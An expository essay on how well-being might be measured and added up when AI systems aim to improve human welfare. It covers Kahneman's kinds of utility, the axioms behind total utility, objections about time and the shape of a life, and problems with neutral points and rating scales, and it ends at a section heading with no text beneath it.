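# Measuring net well-being for AI systems that aim to improve human welfare

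## What can be measured when we measure well-being

Well-being is what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful as a means to something else. Psychologists, economists and government statisticians measure it mainly by asking people how they feel at a given moment, how they look back on an experience, and how satisfied they are with life overall. According to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), close to 90% of the countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, were collecting data on life satisfaction in national household surveys by 2023. The different measures do not always agree, so anyone who tries to improve people's lives by raising measured well-being has to choose which measure to use.

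Developers of AI systems face that decision too. An assistant that gives advice, a recommender that selects videos or a system that plans someone's day needs some quantity that separates better actions from worse ones. Today that quantity mostly reflects short-term approval. Human raters compare an assistant's candidate responses, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Recommenders also tend to pursue short-term reward (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*). *Position* calls for providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, goes further and proposes human flourishing as a technical target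 for AI research. Developers would need a way to measure well-being to act on either proposal.

### Five kinds of utility

Much of the vocabulary for comparing these measures comes from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997), which distinguishes two meanings of "utility". The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used the word to mean pleasure and pain. Economists later used it to mean the weight that an outcome carries in a person's choices, which they infer from the choices themselves. They argued that nobody can observe or measure another person's feelings, and that nobody needs to, because rational people who want to feel good will choose whatever makes them feel good. *Back to Bentham?* rejects both arguments. It calls Bentham's sense *experienced utility* and the economists' sense *decision utility*.

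Experienced utility takes several forms, depending on when and how someone measures it. *Instant utility* is how pleasant or unpleasant one moment of experience is. A researcher can estimate it from what people report at the time or from physiological signs. But most outcomes people care about last longer than a moment. In an example from the 1997 paper, the outcome of a safari in Kenya includes later evenings of showing slides and telling stories.

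*Total utility* is the value of such an extended experience, computed by adding up the instant utility of its moments, each weighted by how long it lasts. An analyst, rather than the person, calculates it from a record of instant utility, using rules that the paper derives from a short list of axioms. *Remembered utility* is a person's own later evaluation of a past experience as a whole. It can differ considerably from total utility because it mostly depends on the most intense and the last moments of the experience.

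*Predicted utility* is a person's belief about how good or bad an outcome will feel. These beliefs are often wrong. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues cite, people repeatedly ate the same ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or listened to the same music, for a week and failed to predict how their liking for it would change. One likely reason is that people judge a lasting state by the transition into it. Someone imagining life as a paraplegic may think of the accident and its aftermath, and so misjudge the years that follow.

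The paper's main illustration is a patient with unusually profound amnesia who has two toasters in his kitchen. The right one works normally, but the left one shocks him when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, so the shock clearly hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten it, so he doesn't expect another and is indifferent between the toasters. Kahneman and colleagues used the case to distinguish decision utility from experienced utility, but the patient's amnesia also determines the other entries in the table below.

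| Measure | Left toaster compared with right toaster |
|---|---|
| Instant utility | Much lower at the moment of the shock |
| Total utility | Lower, by an amount that depends on how intense the pain is and how long it lasts |
| Remembered utility | No difference by the next morning |
| Predicted utility | No difference |
| Decision utility | No difference |

A household assistant that learned about this man's welfare only from his choices would find no reason to throw away the left toaster. Interviewing him each morning about the day before would not give it a reason either.

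The patient is an extreme case, but perhaps less extreme than he looks, because people with normal memories also choose to repeat experiences that contain avoidable pain when those experiences left a better memory. Kahneman and colleagues therefore asked whether such preferences deserve respect. They argued that the usual argument against interfering, that people generally know what is good for them, is less secure than economists assume. They did not conclude that someone should overrule these preferences, and they thought that the value of freedom and the risk that officials will abuse coercive power were sounder reasons not to interfere.

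Total utility is a standard for how an experience *ought* to count, whereas the other four kinds of utility describe what people feel, recall, expect or choose. The paper suggests that economists can think of total utility as the quantity a benevolent social planner would wish to maximise. An AI system instructed to make people better off is in much the same position as that planner.

### Hedonic balance and life satisfaction

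Two further measures matter for the rest of the discussion, and both are closer to what survey researchers collect.

*Hedonic balance*, also called net affect, is pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience over a period. Calculating it requires a zero, called the *neutral point*, which is the level of feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. With a continuous record of someone's day, an analyst could count every moment above the neutral point as positive and every moment below it as negative, and add them up. Surveys provide a rougher measure. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) has interviewers ask how happy, worried, calm and sad people felt yesterday, on scales from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). If a respondent answers 7 for happy, 5 for calm, 4 for worried and 2 for sad, the pleasant answers average 6 and the unpleasant ones 3, so the balance is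 3.

Someone who has a much flatter day and answers 4, 4, 1 and 1 in the same order also gets a balance of 3. The OECD advises statisticians to measure pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately because a person can feel a lot of both, or little of either, on the same day. The scales also run from "not at all" to "all of the time", so the answers mainly measure how much of the day a feeling took up rather than how strong it was.

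*Life satisfaction* is a person's overall judgement of their life. The OECD's standard question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered from 0 to 10. The OECD tells interviewers that the aim is to get a considered evaluation, not the respondent's current emotional state. It recommends this question for surveys that have room for only one on well-being. It also recommends a separate question on how worthwhile people find the things they do, to measure *eudaimonia*, roughly the sense that one is living well.

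People can judge an experience to be better or worse than it feels. Anderson and colleagues give the examples of an athlete who is in physical discomfort but proud of a personal record, and a person who enjoys an evening of snacks and social media while knowing that it is not good for them. Neither example shows whether judgements or feelings should count for more.

### Theories of well-being

What we can measure depends partly on what well-being is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, so they have reason to favour instant utility, total utility and hedonic balance. Critics reply that other things, such as real accomplishment, are also good in themselves. Desire theorists hold that a life goes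 well when the person gets what they want. This favours decision utility if choices are good evidence of what people want, and something closer to life satisfaction if the desires that matter are about one's life as a whole. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, and no one can infer those from behaviour. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, are good for people whatever they feel about them. They need indicators of those goods, and treat a report of pleasure or satisfaction as at most part of the evidence.

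Measures of well-being don't map neatly onto theories of it, and life satisfaction is especially hard to place. Laukkonen and colleagues group it with pleasure under hedonic theories, although the OECD's interviewers ask for a judgement rather than a feeling. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, a chapter written for a Routledge handbook, criticises this kind of grouping because the label "hedonism" covers quite different ideas of happiness, from tranquillity to a surplus of pleasure to satisfaction with life. It also notes that the standard division of theories has no place for those on which well-being consists in being satisfied with one's life or endorsing it. A designer who picks life satisfaction as a measure has therefore not yet chosen a theory of well-being.

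A problem with a measure does not refute the theory behind it. Economists have long doubted that anyone can compare the strength of different people's pleasures. Gabriel and colleagues point out that this is at best an objection to hedonism as a guide for economic and public policy. Pleasure could still be the only thing that is good for people, even if it were very hard to compare.

Kahneman and colleagues wrote that their analysis applies only where a separate value judgement has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion. They thought that such situations certainly exist but do not include all human outcomes, and they did not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain should govern everything people do. Discomfort during a medical procedure, which they discuss at length, is a plausible example of such a situation, though the choice of a career is much less obviously one.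 A designer can take a method for counting feelings from their paper, but has to justify separately the decision to have the system count them.

### Describing people and setting a target

Even a designer who has settled on a theory of well-being can rarely observe well-being itself. No instrument measures pleasure directly, for example, so researchers use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about, such as self-reported pleasure. A proxy has high construct validity when it relates closely to what it stands for, and Gabriel and colleagues note that the easiest proxies to measure often have low construct validity. Income is one example, and illness is a more surprising one. In a study they cite of people towards the end of life, when health might seem to matter most, illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported well-being.

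A proxy can be good enough to describe people and still be a poor target. A simple equation helps to show why:

M = W + E

Here M is the recorded number, W is the person's actual well-being, and E is everything else that affects the number, such as a passing mood, the wording of the question or a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale.

E is a manageable problem for description, because random errors tend to cancel out across a large group and constant errors do not distort comparisons over time. To keep samples large and errors constant, the OECD advises statisticians to sample at least 2,000 people, and ideally 5,000 or more, to use identical wording each year, to survey at the same time of year, and to keep questions about well-being away from questions about income or victimisation. People give higher answers on average by telephone than face to face, but an office that always telephones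 can still see whether its country's score is rising.

Now suppose that an *optimizer*, a system that searches for the actions that score highest on a given measure, uses the same number, M, to rank its possible actions. An action can rank highly because it raises W or because it raises E, and the ranking does not show which. Errors that were harmless in a survey of thousands therefore influence what the system does. The more actions the system can compare, the larger the gap between score and well-being is likely to be for the top-ranked action.

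A strong correlation between M and W in existing data does not remove the difficulty, because an optimizer changes the conditions people were living in when researchers collected the data. Gabriel and colleagues argue that most existing measures rest on correlates of well-being, and that an intervention based on a correlate may fail unless experiments have shown a causal link. They add that people who use an assistant for a long time may adapt their behaviour to it until the original measure no longer means what it did, making it hard to tell whether their lives have improved.

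A system with a single target gives no weight to anything that the target omits, whereas statisticians can publish life satisfaction next to figures on health, safety and income, and readers can weigh them together. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, respond with a broad set of measures, from physical and financial to relational and planetary well-being, and with safeguards so that a gain in one area cannot hide a serious loss in another. They want flourishing to become a governing objective for AI, but they state that their framework is not a ready-made reward function, meaning a formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. They have not calibrated its weights against data or tested it in a field trial. Laukkonen and colleagues worry that a system that treats well-being as one quantity to maximise may take away people's say in what a good life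 is for them, and better data would not remove this concern.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that developers ask willing users about their lives days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate systems, and would train on them only where validation supports it. One objection is that such answers are too noisy and too private to train on. Anderson and colleagues reply that measurement is difficult, but that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which are also proxies and can shape people's lives over the long run without anyone auditing the effect.

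## Adding up the moments of an experience

To calculate total utility, an analyst needs a reading for every moment and a reason to add the readings together. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, imagined a machine that would supply the readings. His "hedonimeter" continually registers how much pleasure a person is feeling and traces the level as a curve on a moving surface. Sometimes the index flickers, sometimes it stays near zero for hours, and sometimes it springs up for a moment. The quantity of happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line. If u(t) is instant utility at time t, the total for an experience lasting from 0 to T is

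U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

When the level is constant, the total is the level multiplied by the duration, so two hours at +3 add up to 6. Periods below zero subtract from the total.

Edgeworth's unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he treated all such increases as equal. He admitted that he could not prove this, and compared it to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely when we are equally undecided about them. He also wondered whether clock time was the right measure of duration, because thoughts and feelings may run faster in some states than in others. A state three units above zero that runs at double speed might count as six. But he suspected that people already combine pace and intensity when they judge how pleasant a moment is, in which case the correction would make little difference.

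The hedonimeter shows what adding up feelings would involve, but not why the area under the curve is the right quantity. Kahneman and colleagues tried to explain why by finding conditions under which anyone who ranks experiences must rank them by a total of this kind.

### The axioms and what follows from them

The theory starts from the *utility profile* of an experience, which is the record of instant utility from beginning to end. Let f, g and h be profiles, and let f & g mean f followed by g. We write f ≽ g if f has at least as much total utility as g, f ≻ g if it has more, and f ∼ g if the two have the same. The theory rests on three axioms.

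| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A neutral period adds nothing | f & n ∼ f, where n is neutral throughout |
| 2 | Raising a moment never lowers the total | If f(t) ≥ g(t) at every time t, then f ≽ g |
| 3 | Replacing one part by a better part improves the whole | If f ≻ g, then f & h ≻ g & h and h & f ≻ h & g |

Most of the argument depends on Axiom 3. It implies *separability*, which means that how two stretches of time compare does not depend on what comes before or after them. For example, if a calm hour is better than a tense one, it is better no matter how the rest of the day feels.

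Theorem 1 states that these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by

V(f) = ∫ v(f(t)) dt

where v is a function that converts each reading into an amount that can be added. The function never decreases, and it assigns 0 to a neutral moment. The theorem also needs a technical condition, which is roughly that tiny changes in feeling do not make the ranking jump.

The proof divides a long experience into equal intervals. Separability implies that each interval contributes to the total independently of the others, so the value of the whole is the sum of the contributions. By Axiom 1, an hour at +4 surrounded by neutral hours is worth the same wherever it falls, so a single function v gives the contribution of every interval. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral.

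The theorem needs v because it assumes only *ordinal* measurement of instant utility and a known zero. Ordinal measurement shows which of two moments is better but not by how much, just as finishing places in a race do not show the gaps between runners. *Cardinal* measurement also shows the size of the difference.

The designer still has to choose v. Suppose one experience lasts ten minutes at +8 and another lasts thirty minutes at +3. If v leaves readings unchanged, the longer experience scores higher, 90 to 80. If v squares pleasant readings, the shorter one scores higher, 640 to 270. Both versions of v satisfy all three axioms, so someone has to judge how much time at one level makes up for a difference in intensity. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, gives the example of a planner who considers one minute at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3, which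 means v(−5) must be twice v(−3). Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, compare this with the way decision theorists use lotteries to measure preferences. An episode with two thirds of its time at one level and one third at another resembles a lottery with those odds.

A fourth axiom removes the choice by requiring that the ranking of two profiles stay the same if the same amount is added to instant utility in both, for an equally long time. Raising an hour from +1 to +2 is then worth exactly as much as raising an hour from +7 to +8. By Theorem 2, Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by the plain integral of instant utility, which is Edgeworth's area. Axiom 3 is not needed as a separate condition because the other three imply it. The fourth axiom is hard to meet with survey answers, since people rating their feelings from 0 to 10 would have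 to make every step the same size.

Even the plain integral does not determine how to add one person's total to another's because, as Skyrms and Narens point out, it has a natural zero but an arbitrary unit. In their example, Peter's totals are 5 for option A and 4 for option B, and Paul's are 2 and 3, so each option sums to 7. If we make Peter's unit a hundred times smaller, his totals become 500 and 400, and A has the higher sum, 502 to 403, although nobody feels any different. Edgeworth avoided this problem by assuming that a just noticeable increase in pleasure has the same value for everyone. A system that serves many people needs his assumption or some other way to compare their totals.

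For a single person, the order of the moments does not matter, because the integral depends only on how much time the person spends at each level of well-being. Two hours at +3 and one hour at −1 come to 5 whichever comes first.

The second corollary is that adding a wholly unpleasant period never raises the total. Let f be any profile, b an unpleasant period and n a neutral period of the same length. By Axiom 1, f & n is exactly as good as f. By Axiom 2, f & b is no better than f & n, because b is lower than n at every moment. So f & b is no better than f. This derivation does not use Axiom 3, so someone can reject separability and still accept the corollary. In experiments described later, people choose to repeat the longer of two painful episodes, which conflicts with this corollary.

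### Total and average

Averaging the same readings can give the opposite ranking. Suppose one person has spent an hour at +5 and could follow it with an hour at +1, and another has spent an hour at −5 and could follow it with an hour at −1.

| Experience | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One hour at +5 | 5 | 5 |
| One hour at +5, then one at +1 | 6 | 3 |
| One hour at −5 | −5 | −5 |
| One hour at −5, then one at −1 | −6 | −3 |

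A system that maximised the average would cut the second pleasant hour, although the person would have enjoyed it. It would also add the second unpleasant hour, which the second corollary rules out. The average violates Axiom 1 as well, because a neutral hour after the hour at +5 would lower it to 2.5.

Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, held that episodes should be evaluated by the integral, but defined a person's objective happiness over a period as the average. The two measures rank options the same way whenever the options cover the same length of time. If the second hour will pass anyway and would otherwise be neutral, the average over both hours is 3 with the pleasant hour and 2.5 without it, so even a system that maximises the average keeps the pleasant hour. Maximising the average becomes dangerous when a system can change which hours count, for example because it averages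 only over the time people spend on activities it has suggested.

Ranking lives by their total well-being can also give awkward results. BLTC Research's website on utilitarianism reproduces a thought experiment from Roger Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). An angel offers you a choice between the life of the composer Haydn, who will die at seventy-seven, and the life of an oyster, which contains only mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. To persuade you to take the oyster life, the angel offers to make it as long as you like. If Haydn's life were worth 100 units of well-being a year and the oyster's 0.1, the oyster's total would overtake Haydn's after 77,000 years.

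Kraut (2024), in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, responds to the philosopher McTaggart's oyster argument. He holds that enough distinctively human goods are better than any amount of the oyster's pleasures, because the two belong to different orders of value. An integral cannot represent this view if lives can be of any length, since enough repetitions of any positive amount will exceed any fixed total. But Theorem 1 covers only experiences up to some maximum length, so a designer could choose a v steep enough that, within a human lifespan, decades of mild pleasure never outweigh one very intense year. The axioms do not determine whether v should be that steep, which is a judgement about value.

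### Can stretches of time be valued separately?

Separability looks false when applied to ordinary events. Kahneman and colleagues themselves point out that whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. In Mitrouchev's example, John plays football and drinks a beer. If he plays football first, he rates it 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he rates it 5, but he rates the football −3 because he has to run on a full stomach, for a total of 2.

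Kahneman and colleagues reply that separability applies to feelings rather than events. Instant utility has to include every effect of what came before and what the person expects next, so the readings already reflect the influence of order. Skyrms and Narens make the same point about a meal. Serving dessert before the main course changes how intense each pleasure is, as well as the order in which they come.

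This reply deals with John's case, because his two afternoons have different profiles and the theory ranks the better one higher. A counterexample would need the same feelings in two different orders, such as 6 then 7 and 7 then 6, and a reason to think one order better. Kahneman argued in 2000 that no such reason is compelling, using a thought experiment that Mitrouchev reports. A man unexpectedly wins $500 and then $10,000, and dies suddenly. He enjoys the prizes more in that order than he would in reverse. But if we knew only that he had two pleasures of given sizes just before he died, we would have no strong reason to care which came first. The death is useful to the argument because it rules out any later feelings about the sequence, though Mitrouchev doubts that it adds anything.

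Mitrouchev concludes that separability is plausible only when two episodes are far enough apart in time not to affect each other, and that the theory may need to include this condition. A theory that added up the values of *events* would certainly need it. The reply makes the condition unnecessary for a theory that adds up the values of feelings, but it also makes planning harder. A system that plans someone's day has to predict how the whole day will feel under each plan, because it cannot simply add a fixed value for football to a fixed value for beer.

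A similar condition appears in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect numerical rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a sum of rewards can represent an agent's preferences only if those preferences satisfy an additivity axiom as well as the standard axioms of rational choice. Otherwise the agent may need a second signal that multiplies rewards. Developers who infer a reward function from people's behaviour may therefore get poor results if those people's preferences are not additive.

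*Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) raises a different difficulty: experiences rarely have a clear start and end. The pleasure of a party begins with the invitation and continues in memories long afterwards. Read calls a stretch of life *personally independent* if it could be added to a life without changing any other part of it. He could not think of an example, and he thought that painful colonoscopies were certainly not one. He provisionally concludes that there may be few cases in which we can confidently use total utility to judge one outcome better than another, except for a whole life measured with instruments we do not yet have.

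Read's argument does not show that Axiom 3 is false. The axiom compares f & h with g & h, where the later period h is the same in both. If choosing f rather than g also changes h, then f being better than g does not show which whole is better. Including the after-effects in the instant utilities does not help an analyst who stops recording when the party ends.

Still, a comparison may not require perfect independence. If one evening is better than another by 20 units, and their after-effects differ by at most 5, the first evening remains the better choice. Read's argument is a bigger problem for decisions whose main effects come later, such as whether to take up a habit or end a friendship.

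### Does it matter when a feeling occurs?

The theory also assumes *time neutrality*, meaning that an hour at a given level is worth the same whenever it happens. Kahneman and colleagues build this in before stating any axioms, by removing dates from utility profiles. They accept that people give more weight to the near future when making choices, but argue that total utility is not an evaluation from any particular point in time. They also note that discounting the future favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits.

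Suppose an evening of drinking brings three hours at +4 and then three hours at −5 the next morning. The total is 12 − 15 = −3. If the next morning counts for only half, the total becomes 12 − 7.5 = +4.5, and the evening looks worthwhile.

Mitrouchev objects that people may have personal reasons to weight parts of the day differently. Someone might feel −2 when he gets up for work and +7 when he plays with his cat in the evening, and care much less about the mornings. Or he might mind the mornings so much that he would not want to repeat the day, even though its total is positive. Mitrouchev adds that weighting all times equally is as much an ethical judgement as weighting them differently.

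However, the example does not clearly show that *time* matters. Someone who gives unpleasant feelings extra weight would do so at any hour. Theorem 1 already allows for this because v can be steeper below zero than above it, which can turn a positive total negative. If the man cares more about his evenings because he values what he does then, he is counting something other than how he feels.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Mitrouchev discusses, imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on the Wednesday. Parfit argued that this is irrational because a pain is no less worth minding when it falls on a Tuesday. He said the same of caring less about pains merely because they are more than a year away. Mitrouchev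 asks whether people always need reasons for such preferences. Even if they do not, it would be hard to justify a system that exposed someone to more pain because of the date.

Reinforcement learning does not require time neutrality. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which sets out when a goal is equivalent to maximising accumulated reward, covers discounted and average reward as well as plain sums. If a system were trained on discounted reward, its objective would differ from total utility even if every reward matched the person's instant utility at that moment.

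### The shape of a life

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman argued that a whole life can be better or worse than the sum of its moments suggests. He compared two lives. One begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. The two lives could contain equal sums of momentary well-being, just as the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 both add up to 15. Velleman thought most people would still consider the improving life better.

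One response is that people who prefer the improving life are not imagining equal sums, perhaps because they assume adults feel success and misery more intensely than children do. Velleman doubted this. He thought people asked to explain the preference would simply say that, other things being equal, a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse.

Giving more weight to later years would produce the preferred ranking, but Velleman rejected that solution too. He thought the value of a life depends on how its events are related as a story. A politician's years of struggle might end in an election victory or in a lottery win that lets him retire. Someone might learn from a misfortune, or might suffer the same misfortune and learn something from an encyclopedia instead. The two lives in each pair could feel the same at every moment, even though the hardship led to the later good in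 only one of them. If that difference matters, no formula can calculate the value of a life from its utility profile, however it weights the moments. This challenges the assumption, behind all the axioms, that the profile contains everything relevant.

The reply that worked for John's football match is much weaker here. It correctly includes pride in overcoming hardship in the readings for later years, but Velleman already accounts for such feelings when he stipulates that the sums are equal.

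In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) offers a stronger version of the reply, suggesting that relations between events can affect how well someone is doing at a particular moment. Receiving a major trophy is a better moment for an athlete who has trained for years than for someone who is given it by accident. If so, the value of a life could depend on its shape and still be the sum of the values of its moments.

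In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown argues that this defence has an implausible consequence. Later events can also change the significance of earlier ones, so Dorsey's defence requires future events to affect how well someone was doing in the past. Suppose the athlete's triumph goes to their head and a year later they lose all their friends. The moment of receiving the trophy might then turn out to have been worse than it was at the time.

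Brown also presents a dilemma about the original example. If the equal sums leave out the value of relations between events, adding it makes the sums unequal and the puzzle disappears. If they include it, the two lives must be equally good, which contradicts the judgement the example was supposed to explain. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) defends the view that the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* distinguishes two senses of "shape" and argues that only one of them can be good or bad for a person at particular moments.

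Even if Dorsey's proposal is right about well-being, it does not defend adding up *feelings* against the objection. A hedonimeter records how the athlete feels on receiving the trophy, and nothing that happens a year later can change the reading. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter can give a simpler answer: the improving and declining lives are equally good, and preferring one to the other is a mistake. For everyone else, total utility leaves something out when the choice concerns the direction of a life. The objection has much less force for an uncomfortable medical procedure, because the order of its moments usually adds little to the story of a person's life.

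A developer who agreed with Velleman could reward a system for how a life turned out as a whole instead of adding up moments, but would then need a way to score life stories. Another obstacle is that, according to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function can encode only goals that make all outcomes comparable and commensurable, so that a loss of one kind always has an equivalent in another. Velleman thought some bad turns might have no such equivalent, because no amount of momentary well-being before or after could make up for them.

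## Weighing pleasant moments against unpleasant ones

Velleman doubted that good feelings could ever make up for some bad turns in a life. Anyone who calculates a hedonic balance assumes that good feelings can at least make up for ordinary pains, and has to decide at what rate. A ranking of moments is not enough to set that rate, because it does not show whether several good hours outweigh one bad one.

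Suppose someone is awake for sixteen hours and has a severe headache for one of them. They rate twelve hours at +1, three hours at +3 and the headache at −8. The balance for the day is

(12 × 1) + (3 × 3) − (1 × 8) = +13

This figure is valid only if zero on the person's scale is the neutral point and one point of pain cancels one point of pleasure. Comparing it with someone else's also requires that the same number represent the same intensity of feeling for both people.

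Fairly small changes to these assumptions make the day negative. If pain counts w times its rating, the balance is 21 − 8w, which is negative when w exceeds 2.625. If the true neutral point is z points higher on the scale, every hour loses z points and the balance is 13 − 16z. A shift of one point brings it to −3. Most of that loss comes from the twelve slightly pleasant hours, not the headache.

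### Is there a recognisable zero?

Kahneman and colleagues argued that people can recognise the neutral point between distress and pleasure, and compared it with feeling neither hot nor cold. Heat and cold differ in quality, so a scale from very cold to very hot is two scales joined in the middle, and they thought the same was true of distress and pleasure. As evidence for a stable midpoint, they cited a standard demonstration in which someone keeps one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other. The person eventually reports that both hands feel alike, neither hot nor cold.

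What feels neutral therefore depends on the context, but Kahneman and colleagues held that the neutral feeling itself is constant. This would make it a fixed point for comparing one person's experiences at different times, and even the experiences of different people. The demonstration also shows that nobody can work out the neutral point from a person's circumstances alone. A system that knew only the water temperature would wrongly assume that the two hands felt different.

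The pails show that people can recognise a neutral temperature, but extending this to feelings relies on analogy. Not all survey scales have respondents identify a neutral point. When people rate how happy they feel from 0 to 6, zero means "not at all happy". Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, consider this a natural zero that probably means the same to most respondents. But it marks only the absence of happiness, and someone who is not at all happy could be calm, bored or in despair.

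### One dimension or two?

People often report pleasant and unpleasant feelings for the same stretch of time. Kahneman and Krueger describe a survey in which 909 working women in Texas divided the previous day into episodes and rated nine feelings in each one from 0 to 6. The women rated "happy" above zero for 95% of the time and "angry/hostile" above zero for 23%. These figures add up to 118%, so the women reported both feelings for at least 18% of the time. They may not have felt both at once, because feelings can alternate within an episode.

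If pleasure and displeasure vary separately, each moment needs a score for each, and the way an analyst combines the two scores affects where zero falls. For the Texas survey, Kahneman and Krueger calculated net affect as the average of three pleasant feelings minus the average of six unpleasant ones. A woman who rates all three pleasant feelings at 1, worry at 6 and the other unpleasant feelings at 0 would average 1 on both, so her net affect would be zero even though she is as worried as the scale allows. Averaging could realistically hide a strong unpleasant feeling in this way because unpleasant feelings are less closely correlated than pleasant ones. Across episodes, the correlation between feeling happy and enjoying oneself was 0.73, but between feeling criticised and feeling worried it was only 0.32.

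Other evidence fits a single dimension better. James Russell's theory of core affect places every emotion on one scale from displeasure to pleasure and on another for how activated the person is. Kahneman and Krueger recommend the theory as a guide for choosing which feelings to ask about. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) used brain scans to look for activity that tracks valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and activity that tracks how strong the feeling is in either direction. They could decode both, using distinct groups of points within several of the same brain regions, and the result held in a second dataset of 62 people. A valence signal that covers both pleasure and pain suggests that the brain represents them on a common scale.

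Placing pleasant and unpleasant moments on a single scale does not give them a common unit. The scale could order every state from agony to bliss without showing that a step below zero matters as much as a step above it. Even if pleasantness and unpleasantness are separate dimensions, one can be subtracted from the other if someone can justify an exchange rate between them. The exchange rate therefore matters more to a net figure than the number of dimensions does.

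According to Kahneman and colleagues, measuring an experience with both pleasure and pain requires two ratio scales that share a zero. On a ratio scale, it makes sense to say that one feeling is twice as strong as another. The analyst can then compare durations with intensities. In the example, the pleasant part of the day lasts 15 times as long as the headache, but the headache is about 5.7 times as intense, at 8 points against the pleasant part's average of 1.4. The day comes out positive because 15 is larger than 5.7, and dividing the first ratio by the second gives the critical weight of 2.625.

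An analyst could estimate how much weight to give unpleasant moments by asking people how many pleasant hours they would accept in return for an hour of severe pain, but people would have to answer by comparing remembered or imagined feelings. Their answers would measure decision utility, the value implied by choices, and would be subject to the errors of memory and prediction that recording feelings moment by moment was supposed to avoid.

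### How differently people use rating scales

Kahneman and Krueger use two people, Jim and Tim, to illustrate why ratings are hard to compare. Jim tends to describe himself in extremes, while Tim rarely uses superlatives, whether he is jubilant or depressed, so Tim's 4 may be equivalent to Jim's 6. *A Happy Probability* (2024), a working paper, argues that cardinal use of a scale requires equal steps and comparability, meaning that a given number represents the same level for everyone. It also notes that asking people to use a scale this way is odd, because there is no logical limit to how happy someone could be and it is therefore unclear what 10 out of 10 refers to.

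Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured these differences directly. They asked 3,358 online respondents to rate things that should look the same to everyone, such as how dark a circle is, on the same 0 to 100 slider that they used for questions about their lives. People who gave high numbers to the circles and similar items also tended to give high numbers for their own well-being. Each person's answers were close to a linear function of everyone else's, which can be written as

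rating = a + b × feeling

where a is a "shifter" that moves all of the person's answers up or down and b is a "stretcher" that spreads them out or squeezes them together.

On a single scale with zero in the middle, a shifter can change the sign of a balance. A person with a shifter of +1 would report +13 for a day that really came to −3. A stretcher changes only the size of the balance. A stretcher of 2 would turn +13 into +26, so a system that added up several people's balances would give this person twice the weight. If pleasant and unpleasant feelings are measured on separate scales, subtracting one from the other removes a shifter that applies equally to both, but not a stretcher.

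Subtracting unpleasant ratings from pleasant ones would not remove all the differences in how people use rating scales. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only about three fifths of the variation in scale use to habits that carry over from one kind of question to another. The rest is specific to the subject of the question, so someone might use higher numbers than other people would for the same level of happiness, but lower numbers for the same level of anxiety. Adjusting for the general habits barely changed how life satisfaction was related to age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Removing both scale-use differences and random response error cut the variance of reported well-being between people by more than half, so much of the apparent inequality in well-being in their sample came from how people answered the questions.

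Some evidence also suggests that people's scales are roughly alike. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 colonoscopy patients every minute. A summary of these estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations, and doctors' and patients' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.67. Such agreement would be surprising if every patient had their own scale. But an observer relies on visible signs, and a patient who groans more than others at the same pain may also rate it higher.

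The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* tentatively concludes that researchers should treat scales as cardinal and comparable until evidence suggests otherwise. This is a reasonable default for comparing the averages of large groups, where individual differences in how people use the scale tend to cancel out. It is less safe for a system that compares two people, or that follows one person whose scale may change. *Shifts in subjective well-being scales* gives the example of someone who rates their life 8 out of 10 until an experience shows them that life can be far better than they had imagined. They now think of the same life as 8 out of 50, so on a form that still runs from 0 to 10, their answer would drop to about 2 even though nothing had got worse.

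### Counting unpleasant time instead

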